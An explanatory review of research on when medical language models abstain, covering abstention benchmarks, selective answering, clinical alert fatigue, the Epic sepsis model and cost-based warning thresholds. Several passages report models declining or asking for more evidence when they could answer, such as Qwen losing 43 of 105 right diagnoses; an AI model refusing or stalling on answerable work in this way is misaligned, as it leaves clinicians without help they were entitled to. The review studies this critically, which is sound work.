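To test whether a model abstains when it should, researchers need questions it shouldn't answer. They can make these by deleting a fact that the answer depends on, or by removing the right option from a multiple-choice question. Usually they also add an option such as "I don't know", because a model that has to choose one of the answers can't abstain.

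*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark built from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key fact deleted, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose the fact most needed to answer correctly and rewrote the question without it.

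A good model would rarely abstain on complete questions and often abstain on those with a deleted fact. None of the models in this table did both on the AMBOSS questions.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 56% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 24% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 1% | 3% |

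Qwen2.5-7B abstained so often that its accuracy on complete questions fell to 25% when it was allowed to abstain. Phi-4 and Llama almost always answered. Larger models, example questions in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. The published abstention rates for four GPT models are all zero, but this is weak evidence because some of those models' other results are identical across different versions of the test, which suggests a recording error.

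Annotators also checked 49 questions from which an important fact had been deleted. Qwen models had answered these questions with the option to abstain. The annotators judged that a clinician would abstain on 38, but the models had abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%). The models had abstained on 2 of the 11 questions that the annotators considered answerable. Deleting an important fact therefore doesn't always make a question unanswerable, so a developer who counts every deletion as a reason to abstain will penalise some sensible answers.

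Machcha and colleagues also found that adding an option to abstain enlarged the conformal sets more than deleting a fact did, and they interpret this as greater uncertainty. Part of the increase is probably mechanical, because an extra option leaves room for a larger set. In one setting, adding this one option increased GPT-4.1-nano's average set size by exactly one, from 5.71 to 6.71.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams, and replaced each right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Five models then had to choose an option and state their confidence.

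| Model | Abstained | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o but made far fewer confident errors. Software that withheld every answer with a stated confidence of 80% or less would have stopped about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 31% of GPT-4o's. For GPT-5, this cut-off would have been much more effective than relying on the model to decline. But it would presumably have withheld many right answers too, because GPT-5's average confidence on the unaltered questions was only 81%.

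In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the original questions but added prompt warnings that the information might be incomplete. Even the strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence by only about one percentage point. This is less clearly a failure, because no information was missing and GPT-5's accuracy did not fall.

The low abstention rates also need careful interpretation, because the question still contained all the facts about the patient. "None of these" would have been a more accurate option than "insufficient information". A model that reached the right answer might reasonably have picked the closest alternative when the right answer wasn't listed. The test is good evidence that models tend to choose from the options they are given, but weaker evidence of what they do when patient information, such as a potassium result, is missing.

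### When every answer agrees and is wrong

Wang and colleagues measured how often a model repeats the same error in every sample. The system they used samples eight answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, it retrieves medical documents and samples eight more, continuing until all eight match or it has done eight rounds.

On 746 MedQA questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. All eight answers came from one model, and Wang and colleagues did not test a panel of models from different developers.

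The software searches for evidence against the unanimous answer and asks the model again with that evidence in the prompt. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. A change of answer is therefore a useful warning, but about three-quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change. The software also checks whether the eight written explanations support one another. Together, the two checks had an AUROC of 0.685 on the unanimous MedQA answers, where agreement alone is no better than chance.

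Wang and colleagues then looked for a cut-off that would keep the error rate among the answers shown at or below 15%. Their method tests a cut-off on calibration questions and accepts it only if a true error rate above 15% would be very unlikely to produce so few errors. For example, 7 errors in 100 answers would pass a simple version of this test, because a true rate of 15% would produce 7 or fewer errors only about 1% of the time.

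The system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. At that rate, it would show about 413 of all 746 unanimous answers and withhold 333, of which roughly 270 were right. It would lose these right answers even though the unanimous answers already met the 15% error target before any were withheld. Much of the loss came from having too few calibration questions to prove that the target was met. With more calibration questions, the system answered 89%. A hospital that wants a guarantee should therefore expect to lose many right answers until it has collected enough labelled cases. The challenge also took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds for the original answers.

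### Training a model to recognise missing evidence

Li and colleagues trained models to judge whether they had enough evidence before answering. They gave a model several versions of the same case, each with different parts of the record, had it answer ten times from each version, and counted how often it was right. They then trained the model so that the probability it gave to "answer now" rather than "seek more information" matched its success rate on that version.

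One case involves a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile and has not passed any stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells.

| Evidence shown | Right answers out of 10 | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 4 | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

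The X-ray shows a blockage but not its cause, which only the biopsy can confirm. After training, the model's confidence is still too high when it has only the history, but any cut-off between 51% and 97% would make it decline to answer until it has the biopsy result. Before training, no sensible cut-off would have done this.

The training helped all four models in the study. For the largest, Kimi K2.6, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84 on emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases and from 0.71 to 0.80 on MedQA cases. The test sets had only 60 and 63 cases. A separate 27-billion-parameter model, trained only on Kimi's success rates, predicted Kimi's success about as well as Kimi did. This may be the most useful finding for hospitals, which might be able to build such a check for a closed model because the check requires only the model's answers and reference labels.

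*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a set of models fine-tuned using official diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. The researchers removed some of the supporting evidence from half of the hospital notes. ConfiDx gives a diagnosis, indicates whether the evidence is sufficient, and identifies which criterion is unmet. In one case, the note pointed to acute liver failure but did not meet the criterion of no history of cirrhosis, so a sudden worsening of long-standing cirrhosis was also possible.

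ConfiDx recognised roughly 60% of uncertain cases in its main test, but an average of 47% for diseases outside its training data and 50% at a different hospital system. Even in the main test, only 21% to 25% of its explanations correctly identified the incomplete evidence.

The researchers also tested ConfiDx with clinicians on 200 cases. The clinicians made a diagnosis, ConfiDx received it and gave its own assessment, and the clinicians then reconsidered. Two experts in liver disease and emergency medicine became 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it. These gains partly reflect how the researchers defined uncertainty, since the uncertainty labels came from the same kind of criteria that ConfiDx had learned.

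The experts' diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate, although ConfiDx disagreed with 28 of their 38 wrong diagnoses and only 14 of their 162 right ones. As a warning of the experts' errors, disagreement would have had a sensitivity of 74% and a positive predictive value of 67%. One plausible reason the experts didn't improve more is that ConfiDx was less accurate than they were, so its alternative diagnosis was often no better than theirs.

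### What to offer instead of a refusal

The response "I can't answer that" doesn't help the clinician. For the newborn with the blocked bowel, a model could give any of four responses that would be more helpful.

| Response | Example | Most useful when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the missing fact | There is no biopsy result | The clinician can order the test | The model names the wrong fact |
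| Ask for it | What did the biopsy show? | The clinician already knows or can quickly find out | Needless questions |
| Offer a range of diagnoses | Hirschsprung disease or another cause of blockage | The next step is the same for all of them | A list too long to use |
| Refer the case | Call a paediatric surgeon | The case is urgent or outside her expertise | Delay and extra work for specialists |

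Naming the missing fact is attractive because the clinician can check it at a glance, and regulators also want software to show when inputs are missing. ConfiDx's explanations suggest that models are still bad at naming what is missing. Conformal prediction can easily produce a range of diagnoses, but how useful that range is depends on the model and the scoring rule. On AMBOSS questions with about six options, Machcha and colleagues' sets for GPT-4.1 averaged 2.4 options with the rule described above and 5.1 with another common rule, which excluded almost nothing.

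In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether models would give a diagnosis, ask for one more item of evidence or refer the case to a clinician. They gave Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra 50 synthetic cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, for a total of 200 situations. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of them. Even when all the evidence was revealed, Qwen asked for more half the time, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

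Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same situations with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. It made 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could ask for more evidence or refer, it avoided 14 of the 32 errors but lost 43 of the 105 right diagnoses. New diagnoses brought the totals to 78 right and 30 wrong, so the added options made Qwen much less useful and hardly any safer. Some of the loss is an artefact of the experiment, because a request for more evidence failed if the case had none left, whereas a real clinician could order another test.

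Qwen's questions did not clearly improve its diagnoses either. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the item it had asked for, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen item, but its accuracy when it did diagnose was similar (65% and 67%). These differences are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that a model may become more likely to answer after asking a question without becoming more accurate. Developers should therefore measure how often the final answer is right as well as how often the model asks questions.

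### When refusals fall on the hard cases

Selective answering withholds answers to the questions that are hardest for the model, and these may be the cases a clinician wanted help with. A clinician who treats pneumonia every week gains little from a model that answers confidently about pneumonia but declines to discuss a rare autoimmune disease.

Whether withholding an answer does harm depends on how well the clinician would do without it. In the example of 1,000 answers, the 200 withheld answers include 140 right ones. If she would get 80% of those 200 cases right unaided, she would make 160 right decisions, 20 more than if she followed the model every time. If she would get only 50% right, she would make 100 right decisions, up to 40 fewer than if she had seen the model's answers. The second situation is realistic, because in Microsoft's study of difficult diagnoses, the AI system outperformed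 physicians by so much that even its less certain diagnoses might have been better than theirs.

Models can be very inaccurate on hard questions. In Wang and colleagues' system, the error rate rose from 13.4% when all eight answers agreed immediately to 58.2% when agreement took four rounds. If an answer is wrong but fluent, a clinician may be more likely to follow it than to catch the mistake.

When a case is hard because information is missing, a correct request for that information, such as a biopsy result, gives the clinician the help she needs. The objection is strongest when the record is complete but the case is still difficult. A hospital could then show the answer with a warning instead of withholding it, provided that clinicians take the warning seriously. To decide whether to show or withhold such answers, it could ask clinicians to answer a sample of the withheld questions unaided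 and compare their accuracy with the model's.

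## Learning from why clinicians ignore electronic alerts

A hospital that attaches warnings to a language model's doubtful answers relies on clinicians to act on them. But doctors dismiss most of the alerts they get from prescribing software, which has checked for allergies, unsuitable doses and drug interactions for more than twenty years. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts.

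Later studies found similar override rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. Between 2019 and 2021, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a 95% override rate at two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced more than three alerts for every drug doctors ordered for an inpatient.

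### How many overrides were justified

Many overrides are sensible. Pharmacists or doctors usually judge them by reviewing a sample of patients' charts against written criteria. For example, they might approve the override of a drug-interaction alert if the patient had already taken the two drugs together without trouble. The table gives the results of an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, as Poly and colleagues report them.

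| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Same drug ordered twice | 29% | 82% |
| Hospital prefers another drug | 85% | 57% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. Doctors often override an allergy alert because the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction.

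These judgments of whether overrides were appropriate depend heavily on who makes them and how. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals from 2009 to 2011, the same years as Nanji and colleagues' study. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts in both studies, but its reviewers considered 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji and colleagues' study. Reviewers within a single study tend to agree closely, so the gap probably comes from different criteria and samples.

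Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients. The review lists all five as finding more adverse drug events.

### The number of alerts and how often they repeat

Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a flu vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about allergies and drug interactions. They accepted about one reminder in five and fewer than one drug alert in a hundred.

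Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and each additional reminder was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when she gets three per visit would accept 14% when she gets four, so the number she accepts per visit would fall slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56. The analysis adjusted for how ill patients were, but it was not an experiment, and clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways.

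About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year. Reminder acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of the repeats.

The number of patients clinicians saw in a year made no difference. This is weak evidence that being busy doesn't matter, because the yearly total mostly reflects whether they worked full-time or part-time and is a poor measure of how rushed each visit was.

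### Overload or learned distrust

One explanation for these results is overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts that they lack the time and attention to pick out the important ones. Another is learned distrust, in which clinicians stop reading a particular alert because they have found it is rarely worth reading. If overload is the main problem, removing any large group of alerts should make clinicians pay more attention to all the others, whereas if it is distrust, a hospital has to make each type of alert more useful.

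In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore came close to testing this when it stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity but kept those for severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The table covers only orders that triggered a single alert, because when an order triggered several, it is impossible to tell which one made the doctor cancel it.

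| Type of alert | Number before | Accepted before | Number after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Same drug ordered twice | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

After the hospital removed all but the severe interaction alerts, doctors paid no more attention to alerts about duplicates and allergies than before, which is evidence against overload as the reason they ignored alerts. They accepted a higher share of interaction alerts, but this doesn't show that they paid more attention to those either. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have raised the average from 2.1% to 3.9% without any change in their behavior. However, 16% of all drug orders still triggered an alert, so the hospital may not have removed enough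 alerts to relieve an overload.

The strongest evidence for learned distrust is that clinicians accept alerts much more often when the information is new to them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. The acceptance rate was 40% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, calculated from the published counts, 96% (912 of 949) for all other patients. An older study, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, shows the same pattern for drug interaction alerts, with the odds of acceptance 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug.

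Distrust of one alert can also spread to others. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US patient safety website, describes a hospitalized teenager who received 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

Overload probably contributes to overrides when several alerts arrive together. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of warfarin alerts in which only the number of less important alerts displayed at the same time predicted inappropriate overrides. But van der Sijs and colleagues' review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

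Clinicians may also simply get used to an alert, however useful it is. The evidence for this is mixed. Clinicians' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found an early drop in response to only one, a flu vaccine reminder. By late in the season, many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

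### The Epic sepsis model

Most drug alerts follow fixed rules, whereas a warning about a language model's answer usually depends on whether a score crosses a threshold. Alerts that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also depend on a score and a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the best-known sepsis model, which Epic supplies with its record system. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the software sends an alert if the score is high enough.

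*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (University of Michigan, 2021) covered 38,455 hospitalisations. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%.

Even the correct alerts were often unnecessary, because clinicians gave most of those 843 patients timely antibiotics anyway. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, or about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

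The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already noticed. When other researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model's accuracy was about 53%, according to HealthITAnalytics.

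Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic objected to the Michigan researchers' low threshold and said a higher one would suit doctors and nurses. With a higher threshold, the model would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it missed at the lower one.

External studies of the Epic sepsis model reported AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% in two Houston emergency departments, where the median alert gave no advance notice.

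Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the thresholds so that the model would flag 60% of the sepsis patients in the analysis.

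| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version is clearly better, but at least about three-quarters of the patients it flags still don't develop sepsis. The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if the patient's blood count isn't available yet. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis patients, so the model flagged only about 42% of the total.

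The alert burden looks much heavier if every score above the threshold counts as a separate alert. Staff would then have to respond to 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still using the first. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to show whether the second version saves lives.

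### Remedies that hospitals have tried

Retiring or repairing alerts reliably reduces their number. McCoy, Russo and colleagues, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe a project at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where 419 alerts appeared a total of 488,425 times a week. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists competed for prizes by reviewing alerts. They checked each alert's logic, looked at how often clinicians accepted it and asked frequent recipients what was wrong with it. They reviewed 84 alerts, of which they switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone, according to VUMC (2022). The weekly total fell by more than 70,000, or 15%. (VUMC's announcement describes all of these as interruptive, but there were only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week to begin with.)

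The Vanderbilt analysis counted alerts but did not test whether clinicians paid more attention to the alerts that remained. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that measured responses. After the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, pharmacists overrode 86% of the remaining ones, compared with 93% before.

Clinicians may accept more of the most serious alerts when software grades alerts by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared hospitals that displayed interaction alerts with and without severity levels. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software graded them and 34% where it did not, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. The study compared existing systems and was not a trial, so other differences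 between the hospitals may have contributed. A rate of exactly 100% would also occur if the software didn't let clinicians continue with the order, and it would then not be evidence of their judgement.

Interrupting doctors only for the most serious problems has had disappointing results. After Bayview did this for drug interactions, doctors still overrode 96% of the severe alerts. The label "severe" may be part of the problem. At the teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88% of "very severe" alerts, half of the alerts warned about combining two types of blood thinner. The software ignored relevant test results and looked for interacting drugs over too long a period, so a patient who had stopped one blood thinner before starting the other could presumably trigger an alert.

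Alerts also fail because they come at the wrong moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart, because they have opened it for another purpose. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It appeared if they opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it, when they could not yet verify the medications. These studies identify a plausible cause of overrides, but they don't show how much improving the timing would help.

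Another option is to send the alert to someone else. At the same teaching hospital, pharmacists reviewed overrides and contacted the doctor only if they thought the prescription should change. They made a recommendation in 3.2% of the cases they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79% of those recommendations, compared with only about 12% of the original alerts. The reviews therefore changed about 25 prescriptions for every 1,000 overrides. This approach spares doctors many interruptions, but pharmacists still have to review the roughly 975 overrides that lead to no change.

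Hospitals and software companies also have a legal reason to keep useless alerts. PSNet notes that developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without one.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Good care may require a high override rate. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, so doctors who responded perfectly to those alerts would have overridden 91% of them.

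Clinicians who override an alert have not necessarily ignored it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they said that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses if the clinicians followed through.

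The rate can also improve while alerts prevent fewer errors. At Bayview, the share of orders that doctors cancelled after an alert rose from 5.3% to 7.4%, but there were far fewer alerts, so the number of cancelled orders fell from about 3,300 to 2,900. The study did not measure how many of the lost cancellations would have prevented harm, so we don't know whether patients were better or worse off.

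An override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are overriding the right alerts. If 10 of every 100 alerts deserve action and doctors override 90, they may have acted on the right 10, or on 10 false alarms while missing every real problem. To find out, experts have to review a sample of alerts and determine how often clinicians act on those that deserve it and how often they act on the others. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also recommends tracking response times, the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards.

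### Applying this to warnings about a model's text

Doctors often override drug alerts because they already know the information in them. A warning about a model's statement is more likely to contain something they don't know, so override rates of 90% may overestimate how often they will dismiss such warnings. Those rates are a better guide to how often clinicians will dismiss comments from language models that review a clinician's own work, such as AI Consult.

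However, checking a warning about a model's text takes more effort than responding to a typical alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. Checking whether a patient takes warfarin is likely to take longer, even with a link to the medication list. That gives clinicians even more reason to stop checking after a few false alarms, so learned distrust is the finding most likely to apply to these warnings too. Distrust is also more harmful here, because a doctor who ignores a drug alert is at least relying on her own judgement, while one who ignores a warning about a draft note may leave in a statement that nobody has checked.

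The evidence on repeated alerts probably applies here too. Some hospitals have a model redraft each patient's summary every night, so a check could flag the same true but undocumented statement every morning. Once a clinician has confirmed the statement, the software should save that confirmation and not flag the statement again unless the patient's record changes.

The sepsis studies suggest that developers should also test whether warnings flag errors that clinicians would otherwise miss. A check that flags only obvious mistakes could have a high positive predictive value and still change little. A hospital could test this by giving clinicians a sample of drafts without warnings and recording which errors they correct.

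Override rates will be even harder to interpret for these warnings than for drug alerts. A cancelled prescription is recorded, but a clinician who dismisses a warning and leaves the sentence unchanged may have checked it and found it correct, or may not have looked at all. The hospital could log whether she opened the source passage and have experts review some of the sentences that clinicians left unchanged after a warning.

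## Setting the threshold when errors differ in cost

Every warning system has a threshold, whether it is set by a number in the software or by examples in a prompt. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms, so the best setting depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the benefit of catching an error.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, C the cost of a false alarm, and B the net benefit of catching an error, after subtracting the time it takes to check. Showing a warning brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger than the loss when

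p > C / (B + C)

If catching an error is worth 19 false alarms, the software should warn about any answer with at least a 1/20, or 5%, chance of being wrong. That includes an answer that is 94% likely to be right. Most warnings will have a better than 5% chance of pointing to a real error, because 5% is the cut-off.

The rule is much older than language models. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) trace it to weather forecasting and note that Pauker and Kassirer introduced it independently in medicine.

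A threshold based on the costs of errors only works if the probabilities are accurate, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out. Suppose a hospital's costs justify a warning when an answer is more than 5% likely to be wrong. If answers that the signal rates as 2% likely to be wrong are actually wrong 8% of the time, the software won't flag them, although it should. Flores and colleagues show that the signal doesn't have to be well calibrated everywhere, as long as answers above the threshold really are more than 5% likely to be wrong and answers below it are less than 5% likely to be. A hospital can therefore take a sample of labelled local cases, find the raw score at which the actual error rate passes 5%, and use that score as its cut-off.

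### When clinicians act on only some warnings

Now suppose clinicians act on only a share r of the warnings that point to real errors. The average gain falls to p × r × B, and the threshold becomes

p > C / (rB + C)

With B still worth 19 false alarms and r equal to one half, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%.

This version assumes that a false alarm is equally bad whether or not the clinician acts on it. That is reasonable for a pop-up that interrupts her work, but less so for a coloured underline that she can skip. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004), a study of weather warnings, assumes instead that a false alarm does no harm unless people respond to it. Under that assumption, if people respond to half of all warnings, true or false, the gain and the loss both halve and the threshold stays at 5%. The truth for clinicians is probably in between. If half of C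 comes from reading the warning and half from checking the answer, the threshold at the same response rate is 7.3%.

Clinicians also act on fewer warnings as false alarms become more common, so r depends on the threshold. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model of this effect, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so 30% respond if forecasters warn at a 30% chance of a storm. If responding costs almost nothing compared with the damage, and forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the best threshold is 58%. The basic rule would give a threshold near zero, at which hardly anyone would respond. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time.

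Raising the threshold doesn't always help this much. In Roulston and Smith's model, it reduced total costs by less than 5% when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, because people would heed few warnings at any threshold. They chose the relationship between threshold and response for illustration, and describe the real one as poorly understood. It is no better understood for warnings about language models, so a hospital would have to try a few thresholds and measure how often clinicians act on the warnings at each.

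### Two settings for one signal

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 contain a harmful error. The hospital can choose between a lenient setting, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a strict one, with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 97%.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 128 | 51 |
| Errors caught | 32 | 22 |
| False alarms | 96 | 29 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 18 |
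| Positive predictive value | 25% | 43% |
| Total value if B = 19C | 512C | 389C |
| Total value if B = 5C | 64C | 81C |

Three-quarters of the warnings at the lenient setting are false alarms, even with a specificity of 90%, because right answers outnumber harmful errors 24 to 1.

Each total is the number of errors caught times B, minus the number of false alarms times C. Moving from the strict setting to the lenient one catches 10 more errors but adds about 67 false alarms, so the two settings break even when catching an error is worth about 6.7 false alarms. The lenient setting is therefore better if catching an error is worth 19 false alarms, and the strict one is better if it is worth five.

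These totals assume that clinicians act on every warning. Suppose they act on 70% of true warnings under the strict setting but only 40% under the lenient one, because they have learned that most of the lenient setting's warnings are false. They then correct about 15 errors under the strict setting and about 13 under the lenient one, even though the lenient one detects more. With B at 19C, the totals are 264C for strict and 147C for lenient. Clinicians would have to act on at least 59% of the lenient setting's true warnings for its total to be higher.

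### Net benefit and decision curves

Dividing the total value by B and by the number of answers gives the net benefit, a standard measure in medical research:

Net benefit = (errors caught / n) − (false alarms / n) × (C / B)

At a threshold of 5%, C / B is 1/19. The lenient setting has a net benefit of 0.027, which is as good as catching 27 errors per 1,000 answers with no false alarms. The strict setting has a net benefit of 0.020.

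A decision curve shows net benefit across a range of thresholds, so people who weigh the two kinds of error differently can each find the net benefit at their own threshold. It also includes two simple policies for comparison, which here are showing no warnings and having clinicians check every answer.

| Value of catching one error, in false alarms | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.3 | No warnings |
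| 1.3 to 6.7 | Strict setting |
| 6.7 to 108 | Lenient setting |
| More than 108 | Check every answer |

A hospital therefore doesn't need to know exactly how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one harmful error. If everyone agrees that the number is between 10 and 50, and clinicians stay attentive to the warnings, the lenient setting is the right choice throughout that range.

Unlike the AUROC, net benefit reflects poor calibration. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every patient's predicted cancer risk by ten. The AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk is 4% and would probably decline a biopsy.

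The formula counts every error the software flags, including those clinicians would have noticed anyway. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, which studies palliative care alerts, corrects for this by modelling what clinicians would do without an alert. This gives a lower, more realistic estimate. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) adds a further refinement by counting the cost of everything that follows from a prediction. It judges uncertainty estimates for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by the average cost per person, including the cost of screening and of handling results too uncertain to use.

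### Separate thresholds for separate severities

If a hospital's labels record severity, it can set a threshold for each level. The values below are made up.

| Possible error | Value of catching it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong allergy | 99C | 1% |
| Wrong dose | 19C | 5% |
| Wrong duration of a cough | 1C | 50% |

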